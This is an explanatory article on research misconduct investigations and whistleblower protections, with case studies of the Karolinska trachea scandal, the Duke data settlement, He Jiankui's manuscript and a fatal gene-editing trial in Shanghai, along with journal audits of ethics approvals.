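Suppose a postdoctoral researcher notices that a graph in a professor's federal grant report cannot have come from the laboratory's data. The postdoc reports this to the university's research integrity officer, who handles such allegations.

The officer starts with an assessment, a quick check that the federal rules cover the allegation and that it is specific enough to follow up. Axios' *HHS updates rules for probing research misconduct* (2024) reports that regulators wanted allegations to go automatically to a full investigation if the university did not finish this check within 30 days. Universities objected, and the final rule sets no deadline, but the university must document its reasons so that the Office of Research Integrity can review them.

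If the allegation passes, the university secures the notebooks, computers and data files, if possible before the professor hears of the complaint. It then has 90 days for an inquiry, which decides only whether the allegation may have substance. If so, the university must begin an investigation within 30 days and finish it within another 180. The investigators have to interview the professor, the postdoc and any other relevant witnesses. The professor can't sit in on the other interviews but receives the transcripts, so the postdoc is unlikely to remain anonymous to the professor. A senior official, who can't be the integrity officer, makes the university's decision.

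The university then sends its file to the Office of Research Integrity, which can ask for more work, close the case, or make its own finding and propose penalties. The accused can contest the finding and penalties before an administrative law judge. Without extensions, the university's part takes up to 300 days (90 + 30 + 180) on top of the assessment.

The postdoc has little say in the case. Pascal explains that some people who report misconduct expect to direct the investigation or see all the evidence, but the office treats them as witnesses. The university does not have to tell the postdoc whether the inquiry led to an investigation. It must limit who learns the postdoc's name during the case, but under the HHS rule this requirement ends once it makes a final finding of misconduct.

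This procedure, revised in 2024, applies to allegations that universities received on or after 1 January 2026. Earlier allegations normally follow the 2005 version, so many universities now run both. Universities had to file their updated policies by 30 April 2026, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *New ORI Final Rule Guidance Documents Released*, and in May the office was still publishing guidance on matters such as how to judge the accused person's state of mind (*New Guidance Documents Available*, 2026). It is too early to say whether the revision works, because an allegation made on 1 January would have reached the office only at the end of October if it took all the permitted time.

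### The employer as investigator

A university that investigates its own professor stands to lose if the charge is true. The professor may bring in large grants, and a finding of misconduct can lead to retractions, bad publicity and having to repay money. The HHS rule bars people with unresolved personal, professional or financial conflicts of interest from running the case, but everyone on the committee may still work for the university.

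There are practical reasons to leave investigations to universities. They hold the records and can order their staff to cooperate. In the 1990s the Office of Research Integrity was already responsible for about 30,000 grants at 2,000 institutions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Question of Integrity*, and could not have sent investigators to all of them. The office can step into a case at any time and reviews the universities' work, though mostly by reading a file the university compiled.

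The office proposed allowing itself to publish notices of university investigations that did not lead to a federal finding, but dropped the idea after universities called it overreach and a threat to confidentiality. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell whether a university is clearing too many of its own people or has unusually honest staff.

The same conflict arises if the postdoc loses their job and complains of retaliation. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Guidelines for Institutions and Whistleblowers* (1995) let such a complaint be resolved through a settlement, binding arbitration, or an investigation by a panel the university appoints. The guidelines are voluntary. If a university follows them, the office accepts its conclusion as final, although the postdoc can still sue under state law. Pascal mentions a large university that investigated one such complaint at length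 and found no retaliation. That finding may have been right, but an outside arbitrator's would be more convincing because the university was judging a charge against itself.

Congress told the health department in 1993 to write binding standards for protecting people who report misconduct. Thirteen years later, Pascal wrote that the office still planned to draft them. The 2024 rule requires universities to take "all reasonable and practical steps" against retaliation but doesn't prescribe a hearing or any compensation.

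### Reports of unapproved experiments

The HHS rule requires universities to protect people who report research misconduct, but the federal definition of misconduct leaves out dangerous experiments that scientists describe truthfully. Universities therefore have no duty under the rule to protect people who report such experiments. Pascal says the office declined several retaliation complaints because the original allegation had not fitted the definition or had not involved federal health funding. A nurse who correctly reports that a surgeon is operating without ethics approval could still fall outside the rule.

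Lying to hide an experiment can be research misconduct even if the experiment itself is not. For example, a surgeon who tells a federal funder that results came from animals when they came from patients has committed falsification.

Otherwise the nurse's complaint belongs with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which handles violations in research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports. The HHS Office of Inspector General called for better guidance for complainants in its report *OHRP Should Inform Potential Complainants of How They Can Seek Whistleblower Protections*. A separate federal statute protects employees of organisations with federal grants if they report a violation of law related to the grant, or a substantial and specific danger to public health. The employee complains to an inspector general, who investigates. If private money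 paid for the experiment, the nurse has to rely on state law and the hospital's policies.

### How often people suffer for reporting

The main evidence on retaliation in American science is more than thirty years old. A 1995 survey by the Research Triangle Institute, commissioned by the Office of Research Integrity, collected responses from 68 people who had reported misconduct. According to Pascal, 69% (about 47 people) had at least one negative outcome, and 25% (about 17) had serious ones, such as losing a position, a promotion or a pay rise.

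The whistleblowers had most of their trouble during the investigation rather than afterwards. According to the Los Angeles Times, two in five had faced a countercharge of misconduct or pressure to drop the allegation. Colleagues had shunned one in four, and one in five had lost research support. Yet three quarters of those who had suffered retaliation said they would not hesitate to report misconduct again.

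Scientists who were accused and cleared did almost as badly. In a companion survey for the Office of Research Integrity, 60% of 52 such scientists reported at least one negative action against them. For 37% this included the threat of a lawsuit, and three people said their employers had fired them. They blamed their accusers more often than anyone else. A misconduct case seems to hurt people on both sides, so some of the harm that whistleblowers describe may come from being in a bitter dispute, even if nobody set out to punish them.

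Both surveys are limited because the researchers drew their samples from the office's files, which miss the many cases that universities close early. The surveys also rely on people's own accounts. Someone whose contract was due to end anyway may sincerely believe that the complaint ended it, and Pascal describes cases where the university had made its decision before the allegation.

Estimates of how often whistleblowers face retaliation depend heavily on how researchers find them. India Environment Portal's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* describes a sociological study that began with the telephone numbers of nearly 1,000 people who had called a whistleblowers' support line. Employers had fired or forced out 69% of those who had reported a problem inside their organisation. This figure is probably far too high for whistleblowers overall, because people whose complaint went smoothly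 have no reason to call a support line. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* uses surveys of federal employees at large. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report also perceived threats or reprisals. That is a better guide to the ordinary risk, but most federal employees are not scientists, and they have civil service protections that a postdoc on a one-year contract lacks.

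The Office of Research Integrity tried but failed to extend its 1995 survey. Greene, Bonito and colleagues (2011), in *Whistleblowers in Research Misconduct Cases*, explain that officials now interpret the confidentiality rules so strictly that the office could not share the names of people who had reported misconduct. This strict reading of rules meant to protect whistleblowers made it harder to find out whether they were safe, so the team interviewed 102 research integrity officers instead.

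The officers' answers show who uses the system, though they can't measure retaliation. Only 23% of the most recent people to file an allegation were students, technicians, postdocs or others in junior posts. Eleven officers had dealt only with people who considered filing but didn't, and six of those eleven people were junior. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the European survey in which doctoral students and temporary staff were the least likely to say that anyone had reported the case they knew of.

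At the first meeting, 68% of officers discussed protection from retaliation, but only 25% discussed the possibility of experiencing it. Few universities (14%) had a policy of assigning an adviser to the person reporting. Most officers (93%) warned people that they would have to follow up any substantial information about misconduct, which is honest but leaves little room for someone who only wants advice.

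### The Karolinska doctors

Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Oscar Simonson, four doctors in Stockholm, had treated Paolo Macchiarini's patients or worked with him. In 2014, when two of his three patients at Karolinska University Hospital had already died, they compared his published papers with the hospital's medical records and found that the papers described the synthetic windpipes as working much better than they had.

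The doctors complained to the Karolinska Institute, the medical university where Macchiarini did his research. By their own account, hospital managers threatened them with dismissal and accused them of breaching patients' privacy by opening the records. The institute asked an outside investigator, Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery from Uppsala, to examine the case, and in May 2015 he concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. Macchiarini submitted a rebuttal, and that August the institute's head, Anders Hamsten, overruled Gerdin. Hamsten cleared Macchiarini of misconduct but criticised some carelessness.

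The doctors had good evidence, someone to report to and a favourable independent report, but they still lost because the final decision belonged to the institution that had recruited the surgeon. That outcome was reversed because the Swedish public broadcaster showed a documentary series about the operations in January 2016. Hamsten resigned the following month, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March.

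The institute reopened the case, and in June 2018 it held seven researchers responsible for misconduct. They included Macchiarini and Grinnemo, a whistleblower who had co-authored an early paper about the first patient. The institute also criticised other whistleblowers who had co-authored Macchiarini's work.

There is a reasonable argument for holding co-authors responsible even when they report the misconduct. They vouch for the paper, and a rule that forgave anyone who complained would let a guilty scientist escape by accusing a colleague first. But the people who can prove that a paper is false have often helped to write it, and if they expect a finding against themselves, their safest course is to say nothing. Competition authorities deal with a similar problem by reducing or waiving fines for the first company to expose a cartel it belonged to. A research body could likewise record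 a co-author's share of the responsibility and say that it imposed no penalty because the co-author came forward.

Since January 2020, a national board in Sweden, rather than the university, has decided whether a researcher is guilty of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. This addresses the conflict of interest that defeated the doctors' complaint in 2015. But it would not have helped them stop the operations, because the board's remit, which is almost the same as the American definition of misconduct, does not cover operating on people without proper scientific support.

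### Joseph Thomas and the Duke data

Joseph Thomas, a laboratory analyst at Duke University, used the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to combat fraud by suppliers to the Union Army. The law lets a private person sue, on the government's behalf, anyone who has knowingly obtained federal money with false statements. If the suit succeeds, the person who sued keeps part of what the government recovers.

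In 2013 Duke discovered that Erin Potts-Kant, who ran lung-function tests on mice for one of its laboratories, had been charging personal shopping to university cards. That led her colleagues to look more closely at her data, and some of it turned out to be altered or invented. Thomas sued Duke the same year, alleging that it had used the data to win and keep federal grants and had failed to tell the government the data was unreliable when it had reason to know.

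Such a suit stays under court seal while the government investigates and decides whether to take it over. In this case, the government left the suit to Thomas. In March 2019 Duke agreed to pay $112.5 million, and the Department of Justice said the settlement covered 30 grants from the National Institutes of Health and the Environmental Protection Agency. Thomas received $33.75 million, or 30% of the settlement, the most the Act allows. No court ruled on how much Duke's managers had known.

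The sums are large because the Act triples the government's loss and adds a penalty for each false claim. If a university won a $10 million grant with faked data, it could owe $30 million plus penalties. The person who sued would receive 15% to 25% of the $30 million if the government took over the case ($4.5 million to $7.5 million), and 25% to 30% if it did not ($7.5 million to $9 million).

This changes the calculation for a potential whistleblower. Suppose a scientist thinks that reporting carries a 25% risk of ending a career worth $2 million, an expected loss of $500,000. Without a reward, they need a strong conscience to report. If a successful suit would bring them $5 million, a 10% chance of winning covers the loss. Only the 25% is a real figure, the share who reported serious harm in 1995. Few scientists can expect anything like Thomas's payment, since most faked data supports much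 smaller grants.

### How the protections compare

Thomas had a financial incentive, and the Karolinska doctors had very little. Then, in October 2019, the European Union adopted a whistleblower directive that offers no rewards but makes retaliation much easier to prove. Member states were supposed to put it into national law by December 2021.

| | Whom it covers | What the person must show | What they can get |
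|---|---|---|---|
| HHS rule | Anyone who alleges misconduct in federally supported health research, and witnesses | A reasonable belief that the allegation is true | Whatever protection the university arranges; no set compensation |
| False Claims Act, reward | Almost anyone with inside evidence | That someone knowingly or recklessly made a false claim that mattered to the government's decision to pay | 15% to 30% of the money recovered |
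| False Claims Act, retaliation | Employees, contractors and agents | That they suffered because they tried to stop false claims | Their job back, double back pay, other damages and legal costs |
| EU directive | Workers, including former staff, job applicants, contractors, volunteers and trainees | Reasonable grounds to believe the report was true and concerned a breach of listed EU laws | Compensation and interim relief under national law |

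The EU directive's protections would all have helped the Karolinska doctors. In an ordinary retaliation case, the employee has to prove why the employer acted, although the employer has most of the evidence. Under the directive, the employee only has to show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, and the employer must then prove that it had another, legitimate reason. The directive also requires a reply on what has happened to a report, normally within three months, and it protects people who go to the press if the proper channels fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent.

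The American rule and the directive cover nearly opposite kinds of misconduct. The HHS rule protects an American scientist who reports invented data in a federal grant, but not one who reports an unapproved experiment. The directive's list of laws includes the EU regulation on clinical trials, so it protects an employee who reports an illegal drug trial. Invented data in a basic biology paper usually breaches no law on the list, unless the researcher used it to obtain EU money. Member states can extend the protection in their national laws.

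In 2000 the US Supreme Court held that private people cannot use the False Claims Act to sue a state, and courts usually treat public universities as part of the state. Thomas could use the Act against Duke because Duke is private, but an analyst with the same evidence at a large state university probably could not have used it against the university.

### Who is left out

Legal protections for whistleblowers help foreign colleagues the least. Pierre Delaere, a Belgian surgeon, accused Macchiarini of misrepresenting his results before the four Stockholm doctors did, and the institute rejected his complaints too. The institute could not fire Delaere, so a ban on dismissal would not have protected him. Outsiders like him risk harms that no employment law covers, such as a hostile review of their next paper or a lost invitation. He Jiankui's American confidants were in the same position. They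 could not sue under the False Claims Act unless federal money was involved, and the EU directive protects only people who learned of a breach through their work.

Students are partly protected. The HHS rule counts them as members of the university, and the 1995 guidelines treat the loss of a degree or a place on a course as possible retaliation. The EU directive includes unpaid trainees but does not mention ordinary students. A doctoral student with an employment contract is clearly a worker, while one on a scholarship may have to argue that they are. A supervisor can also do great damage with a lukewarm reference, and hardly any student could prove that it was retaliation.

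Patients' families often see the harm first, but these laws treat them as bystanders. A mother who reports that her son's surgeon never had ethics approval can complain to a regulator or sue for negligence. She needs someone with a duty to answer her, not protection from dismissal, but none of these laws clearly creates that duty.

Even when the law fully covers whistleblowers, it may compensate them without restoring what they lost. The Scientist's *Veteran Whistleblowers Advise Other Would-Be Ethical Resisters To Carefully Weigh Personal Consequences* describes Carolyn Phinney, a researcher who won $1.246 million in court but was still unemployed and had post-traumatic stress disorder. In *Whistleblowing and research integrity* (2016), Devine and Reaves, who work for an American group that supports whistleblowers, also consider legal protections valuable but insufficient. Speed may matter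 as much as the size of an award, since Pascal found that universities could sometimes reverse retaliation if they heard of it early, but that the harm was often permanent after a long delay.

### Anonymity, rewards and false reports

According to Pascal, under 10% of the allegations that the Office of Research Integrity receives lead to a finding of misconduct. The share was higher, about 30%, among cases the office had formally opened and closed by the mid-1990s, because the office discards many allegations before they become cases.

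Neither figure shows how many reports are malicious, and no one seems to have counted them. An allegation can fail without being malicious, because the notebooks have disappeared or an honest witness mistook carelessness for fraud. But a mistaken report can do as much damage as a malicious one, and 60% of cleared scientists suffered for having been accused. Any measure that brings in more reports therefore needs an easy, private way to discard weak ones early.

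Anonymity is least risky when investigators can check the evidence without knowing who sent it. If someone reports that two papers contain identical graphs, investigators can compare the graphs themselves. An anonymous claim that a professor told the laboratory to delete results is harder to assess, because its value depends on who heard the instruction and whether they can answer questions. In practice, few people ask for anonymity from their university. Of 77 integrity officers who had handled an allegation, six told Greene and colleagues that the person who made the most recent one had stayed anonymous. People who insist on anonymity may, however, avoid the university and post their evidence online.

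Whistleblowers who go public also risk being sued for defamation. Pascal cites an American case in which a woman kept publicly accusing a scientist after her institution had cleared him. He sued her, and a jury awarded him $75,001. The court accepted that she had been entitled to report her suspicions, but not to publicize them after the investigation.

Rewards could attract opportunists, but the False Claims Act has some defences against them. A whistleblower has to present the evidence to a court, and a judge can make them pay the defendant's legal costs if the claim was clearly frivolous or meant to harass. Lawyers who are paid only if they win have little reason to accept a weak case. The suit is also kept secret, or "under seal", at first, which protects an innocent university from bad publicity. But during that time, other scientists may go on building on false data, and doctors may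 go on treating patients based on a false medical study.

Rewards also depend on there being money to recover. They can work when a university has won large federal grants with invented results, but they offer nothing to a nurse who knows that a private clinic will transfer an edited embryo next month, because the government has not paid for the procedure. The European approach would help the nurse more. It protects people who report to a regulator, or who go to the press when danger is imminent, and it requires the employer to explain any dismissal.

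## Journals and reviewers as late detectors

The doctors in Stockholm and the analyst at Duke worked close enough to the research to see what was wrong with it. Journal editors and peer reviewers, the outside experts who assess a paper before publication, see only what the authors send them, usually after the experiment has ended. But editors have leverage that few other outsiders have, because authors want to be published.

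### What editors check and what they take on trust

Editors at leading medical journals expect a trial report to include a registration number, the name of the ethics committee that approved the study, a statement that the participants consented, and declarations of funding and conflicts of interest. They can easily check the registration number by opening the entry and comparing the dates. To confirm the approval, they would have to write to the committee, which few seem to do routinely. Consent forms stay at the hospital because they carry patients' names. If a patient's parents paid for the work, the editor will probably learn of it only if somebody mentions it.

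In practice, editors mostly check that each statement is present. This catches missing statements, as when reviewers noticed that William Halford's herpes vaccine trial had no ethics review, but not false ones.

What editors ask for also depends on the kind of paper. The registration rule covers trials on people, so an editor handling a study of mice and monkeys has no routine reason to ask about patients, even if the same laboratory is about to treat one.

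### Where He Jiankui sent his paper

He Jiankui's manuscript, "Birth of Twins After Genome Editing for HIV Resistance", reached *Nature* in about the third week of November 2018. Two years earlier, the journal had promised extra ethical scrutiny for research that edited embryos in the laboratory. Three people told MIT Technology Review that *Nature*'s editors at first thought the paper worth sending to reviewers.

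The editors cancelled the review on 26 November, as the news spread around the world. According to someone copied on part of the correspondence, they said they were cancelling because He Jiankui's university had disavowed any knowledge of the work. The university issued that denial because of the press coverage, but the editors could have asked it about the experiment a week earlier, although that would still have been too late for the twins, who had already been born. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, tells editors who suspect an ethical problem in a submission to question the authors and, if the answers are unsatisfactory, to contact their employer.

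*Nature* later ran an unsigned editorial about who could have prevented the experiment by raising the alarm. When the story broke, its editors and some of the senior scientists whom the Associated Press had asked for comment in confidence had held the manuscript for about a week. One of those scientists, Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, was aghast because the data suggested to him that the editing had gone wrong in ways the paper did not acknowledge. Confidentiality kept several other well-informed people quiet.

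On 28 November, the day He Jiankui presented his data in Hong Kong, his publicist asked bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review, whether it could put the research online quickly. The editors replied that they needed 48 hours to decide and might refuse work that described anything illegal or unethical, but they never heard back.

By 3 December the manuscript was under review at *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. One source said *JAMA* had asked for it. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who reviewed it, said it had 11 reviewers, about three times the usual number. Church noticed that the twins might have been conceived and born at a different hospital from the one that had supposedly approved the experiment. Reviewers have no access to a hospital's files, but Chinese investigators did, and in January 2019 they announced that the ethics certificate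 was fake.

Church says *JAMA* rejected the paper that month, although MIT Technology Review heard that the review might be continuing in some form. *JAMA*'s editor-in-chief, Howard Bauchner, would not comment on a confidential submission.

### Should journals publish unethical research?

In *Ethics and Clinical Research* (1966), the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher made the best-known argument against publishing unethical research. The paper described unethical experiments that leading journals had printed, and compared their results to evidence the police obtained illegally, which American courts can exclude even when it is true. Beecher accepted that medicine would lose some knowledge, but thought it would lose more by rewarding the people who produced it.

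Several people involved in He Jiankui's case reasoned the same way. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor who works with a team that edits embryos, pointed out that a paper in a major journal brings fame. Church worried about setting a precedent for papers with "less-than-ideal human-subjects approval". Richard Sever of bioRxiv imagined having to thank Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor who experimented on twins, for his submission.

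Bauchner saw the opposite danger and asked whether a scientifically valid but unethical study should "stay in the shadows." He also noted that doctors had once considered some now-accepted treatments unethical. Musunuru thought anyone tempted to try again should read the manuscript, because it revealed safety problems that even an ethical and approved project might not be able to avoid. Church added that the full data might help doctors decide how to monitor the twins' health.

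Refusing to publish deters only researchers who expect a refusal. He Jiankui seems to have expected *Nature* to take his paper, so the prospect of refusal did not deter him. It might deter the next researcher, who knows what happened to him. But withholding the data certainly leaves other scientists and the twins' doctors knowing less.

MIT Technology Review polled a dozen experts about the manuscript. All of them opposed publishing it in a scholarly journal, but all wanted to see it. Their answers suggest a compromise in which a regulator or a registry could release the data from an unethical experiment alongside criticism of it, without giving the researcher a publication to put on a CV. MIT Technology Review did roughly this in December 2019, when it printed excerpts from the manuscript with experts' comments.

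The argument for release is strongest when a participant has died, because another team may be about to give someone a similar treatment.

### A girl's death in Shanghai

In July 2023 a couple approached Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine, about their young daughter. She had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare condition that slows a child's development, caused in her case by one wrong letter of DNA. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* describes the condition as not life-threatening, and her symptoms were milder than some other patients'. Qiu planned to correct the letter in her brain cells. The plan was less radical than He Jiankui's because she could not have passed the change on to children, but she would be the first person to receive a gene-editing treatment aimed at the brain.

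The team used viruses to carry the genetic instructions for the editing tool into her cells. Palmgren (2026) explains in *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death* that the instructions were too long for one virus, so the team split them between two, and a neuron had to receive both. As a hypothetical example, if each virus reached a third of the neurons at random, only about one neuron in nine (⅓ × ⅓) would get the complete tool. Experts doubted that the treatment could edit enough neurons. Giving more virus would help, but large doses can provoke a fatal immune reaction.

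China allows major hospitals to approve what it calls investigator-initiated trials themselves, without going through the national drug regulator. McCarthy, in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, cites an analysis that counted more than a thousand such trials of cell and gene therapies since 2015, with over 30,000 participants. Xinhua Hospital, which belongs to the medical school, used this route. Robin Lovell-Badge, the British biologist who helped organise the Hong Kong summit, told BioNews in *Child dies after experimental genome editing in China* that the hospital had essentially allowed the treatment as a last resort, but was perhaps also too keen to be first.

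The city of Shanghai later investigated, and 央视新闻, the news service of China's state broadcaster, gives the full findings in *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026). The hospital's ethics committee found the safety evidence insufficient and asked for more, but approved the trial on 2 January 2025 without receiving it. A safety study in monkeys ended that February, and according to Palmgren all four animals had developed moderate to severe liver damage. Qiu's team did not pass the results to the doctor in charge of the trial in time, so nobody at the hospital acted on them.

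The parents signed the consent form on 20 February. It mentioned serious complications but did not draw attention to the risk of death. The family recorded Qiu promising "no safety catastrophes". Doctors injected the viruses into the girl's spinal fluid on 24 March. She died on 31 March, aged six, of thrombotic microangiopathy, in which clots form in small blood vessels and damage the organs.

The ethics committee met two days later, judged the death "definitely related" to the treatment and called for the trial to end. In September a district health department fined the hospital about $3,600 for overseeing the trial poorly and for failing to list it in the national database as commercially sponsored. The family says the hospital also ordered verbal counselling for Yu Yongguo, one of the lead doctors. So the hospital and the local authorities identified the violation within six months, but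 they didn't tell the public or other researchers.

### Fourteen months at *Nature*

Qiu's team had sent a paper on the animal experiments to *Nature* before the hospital approved the trial. The journal was handling the paper throughout the girl's treatment, but its deputy editor, Victoria Aranda, told Retraction Watch that the authors had never mentioned a planned trial.

| Date | Event | Days since submission |
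|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | Qiu's team submits the paper | 0 |
| 2 January 2025 | The hospital's ethics committee approves the trial | 12 |
| 24 March 2025 | Doctors treat the girl | 93 |
| 31 March 2025 | The girl dies | 100 |
| 18 February 2026 | *Nature* publishes the paper | 424 |
| 23 July 2026 | *Science* and Retraction Watch report the death | 579 |
| 13 November 2026 | Shanghai announces its findings and penalties | 692 |

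The authors revised the paper several times and added animal experiments and data, but they left out the results of the monkey safety study, the girl's death and her family's money. The paper was published almost 11 months after their only patient died. In it, they wrote that "bridging the gap between preclinical research and clinical translation remains a significant challenge".

Two public documents could have made an editor curious. One was the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov. In July 2026, Borrell found in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* that nobody had updated the entry for more than a year, so it must have been online by July 2025, at least seven months before *Nature* published the paper. A search for such a rare syndrome would presumably have brought up few other trials. The entry would have shown that the authors' institution had planned to treat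 a patient, though it did not record the death.

The other was an earlier version of the paper. Its abstract, *Behavioral Improvement Through In Vivo Base Editing in a Mouse Model*, said that the team had identified the mutation in a child with the syndrome, and the authors thanked patients' families for their "participation and support". The team removed the family's genetic data and any reference to the family before *Nature* published the paper. Anyone who compared the two versions would have seen these changes, though there could have been an innocent reason for them, such as privacy.

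No rule required an editor to look at either document. The journal had received an animal study, and on its face it was one.

### From a small fine to two dismissals

The *Nature* paper led to the exposure because the parents learned of it. They feared it would give other families false hope, and asked for an investigation and a retraction. The university refused. In March 2026 the parents wrote to Retraction Watch, a news site that reports on flawed research, questioning the paper's integrity.

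The reporter Brendan Borrell took up the case in April. *Chinese university launches probe into girl’s gene-editing death* (Travis, 2026) reports that the parents supplied the monkey study, financial records and recordings of their conversations with the team. Borrell interviewed them repeatedly and checked their account with independent sources. He said in *6岁女童死于基因编辑，报道者回应* (正面连接, 2026), an interview in the Chinese media, that nothing he found contradicted the parents. He gave the people and institutions in the story more than a month to reply, and none did.

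*Science* and Retraction Watch published on 23 July. Within days the university announced an inquiry, and on 29 July *Nature* attached a note to the paper warning of concerns, including about its data. The journal said it would act once its own inquiry was complete and the authors had been able to respond.

Shanghai's investigators announced their findings on 13 November, 16 weeks after the story. They found no fabricated data, but they did find that the team's methods differed from those it had described and that it had presented data from one batch in separate places without saying so. An American university might have been harsher, because leaving out the monkey study could count as falsification under US rules.

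The investigators also traced the money. The parents had contributed 5.337 million yuan to the research:

- 3.458 million went to a company in Guangzhou that made the viruses.
- 1.379 million went to a company in Sichuan that tested the treatment on large animals.
- 500,000 went to an education foundation.

They had also given members of the team cash and gifts worth about 1.06 million yuan. The paper's first author, a hospital researcher surnamed Yang, took 900,000 yuan in cash and some expensive liquor. Qiu took liquor and electronics worth about 100,000 yuan. Including the gifts, the total is about 6.4 million yuan, close to the $860,000 the parents say they paid. The recipients have since returned the gifts or handed them in.

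The authorities dismissed Qiu and Yang, barred both from government research projects and awards for five years, and entered them in a national database of serious research offenders. The trial's clinical leader lost the post of research director, dropped two job grades and also received a five-year ban. The head of the ethics committee's office lost that job and dropped one grade, while the committee's chairman, a former vice-president of the hospital, received only a serious warning from the Communist Party. A former head of the hospital's clinical research centre was demoted. Two junior members of Qiu's team received warnings for accepting 30,000 yuan each.

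Most of what the investigators punished had been in the hospital's records since April 2025. The undisclosed paper and the gifts were additional offences, but publicity probably explains more of the difference between a $3,600 fine and two dismissals. Neither the official findings nor The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) mentions a retraction of the *Nature* paper.

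### Two more deaths

Less than two weeks after the story about the girl, another company disclosed a death from a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that HuidaGene Therapeutics, a Shanghai firm, made the announcement on 5 August after a months-long investigation by the news site STAT. A child with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, had died in August 2025 after a high dose of an experimental gene-editing treatment. This trial was also investigator-initiated, and it had enrolled only boys aged four to eight.

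HuidaGene said the hospital's ethics and oversight bodies had received a report of the death on time. The company also said it had submitted its analysis for peer review in January 2026 and would share the details when a journal published them. But a company can post results in a registry to warn others before its paper is published, since the medical editors' committee does not count such postings as prior publication.

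HuidaGene's chief executive left the company in 2025 after pushing unsuccessfully for full disclosure of what had happened, according to 许 (2026) in *半月内两起儿童基因编辑试验死亡事件曝光*. At a conference that May, he had said that the first boy, on a low dose, produced only traces of the intended protein. The company went on to use about 100 trillion viral particles per kilogram of body weight, a dose he later acknowledged was known to risk serious side effects.

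Prompt news of the girl's death probably would not have saved the boy by itself. He died of a different immune reaction, his dose went into the bloodstream rather than the spinal fluid, and researchers already knew that high doses of these viruses had killed patients elsewhere. But he died less than five months after she did, and the news would have given his parents and doctors one more reason to hesitate.

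The third death to surface was in a trial of a treatment from RiboX Therapeutics, a company working on autoimmune disease. In August, two US lawmakers cited all three deaths when they urged the Food and Drug Administration to examine Chinese study data more closely.

Musunuru, who had read He Jiankui's manuscript for the Associated Press in 2018, also knew early on about both gene-editing trials. "I remember vividly thinking this isn't going to end well," he told Cross (2026), in *Three deaths in China shake trust*. Musunuru was in a harder position than He Jiankui's confidants, because these trials had real hospital approval and it is not obvious what rule violation he could have reported.

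New Chinese regulations that took effect in May 2026 restrict such trials to top-tier hospitals. They also require researchers to report adverse reactions to the authorities, though not necessarily to the public.

### Two audits of published papers

Reporters and, in Shanghai, two determined parents exposed these cases. Researchers have also looked for violations by comparing large numbers of published papers.

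Wendy Rogers, an Australian ethicist, led one such audit, *Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources and ethics review* (2019). China had long taken organs for transplant from executed prisoners, who could not freely consent, and professional standards rule out publishing research that relies on such organs. Rogers and colleagues searched three databases for English-language papers from January 2000 to April 2017 on people who had received hearts, livers or lungs in mainland China. They found 445 studies, covering 85,477 transplants, and recorded what each paper said about the donors.

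In 412 papers (92.5%) the authors did not state whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and in 439 they did not report that the donors had consented. Yet 324 papers (73%) included a statement that an ethics committee had approved the research. Those statements may well have been true. The committees were approving research on the recipients, so a standard ethics statement can be accurate without showing where the organs came from.

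Some authors said that they had used no prisoners' organs, but 19 of their papers included a total of 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme. A reviewer who knew that date could have challenged the claim without further investigation.

In an article published in February 2019, Rogers and colleagues called on journals to retract the papers pending investigation. By August, *PLOS ONE* and *Transplantation* had retracted 15 papers, equal to about 3% of the number the audit had covered. The journals had published them between 2008 and 2014, so readers had been relying on them for five to 11 years.

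The other audit concerned the IHU Méditerranée Infection, a research hospital in Marseille. Its director until 2022 was Didier Raoult, who became famous for promoting the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals* (Frank et al., 2023) compared the ethics approvals cited in 456 of the institute's studies. The same approval number appeared in 248 of them, although the studies involved different subjects, samples and even countries. Another 39 studies on humans gave no approval number.

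One approval can legitimately cover several studies, for instance if they all use the same stored samples, so a repeated approval number is not in itself proof of wrongdoing. But it is hard to see how one approval could cover 248 studies as varied as these. An editor who received any one of the papers would have seen a normal-looking number, and the pattern became visible only when somebody compared the papers.

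Frank and colleagues wrote to the journals and followed their responses for more than 10 months. In December 2022 the publisher PLOS attached warnings, called expressions of concern, to nearly 50 of the institute's papers. Retractions took longer. The journal retracted the institute's most famous paper, a small hydroxychloroquine study from March 2020, in December 2024, partly because it could not establish that ethics approval had come before the first patients joined. By then journals had retracted more than two dozen of Raoult's papers.

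The two audits show that journals can publish hundreds of papers with missing or doubtful ethics information before anyone objects. They don't show how common such problems are in medical research generally, because both teams looked where they already had reason to suspect them.

### What editors could ask for sooner

Editors have the most influence before a study begins, when a researcher who hopes for a good publication is still deciding how to run it. The registration rule relies on this influence, and it led even He Jiankui to file a public entry, though late. For such a rule to work, researchers have to know about it in advance and believe that editors will enforce it.

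For a paper on animal tests of a treatment, editors could ask whether anyone has given the treatment to a person or plans to, and ask again before publication. Qiu's honest answer would have been that a trial was planned in December 2024, and that the patient had died by early 2026. He might have lied both times, but Yang, who worked at the hospital and shared responsibility for the paper, would have had to go along with the lie. A false answer would also have given *Nature* simple grounds for retraction, whereas it now has to investigate what the authors should have volunteered.

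Frank and colleagues want journals to make authors upload the approval document itself. This would expose an approval for a different study, or one dated after the first patient enrolled. For high-risk trials, the editor should also write to the committee, at an address the editor has found independently. Even that might not have exposed He Jiankui's certificate, because the head of the committee whose approval he claimed had defended the experiment.

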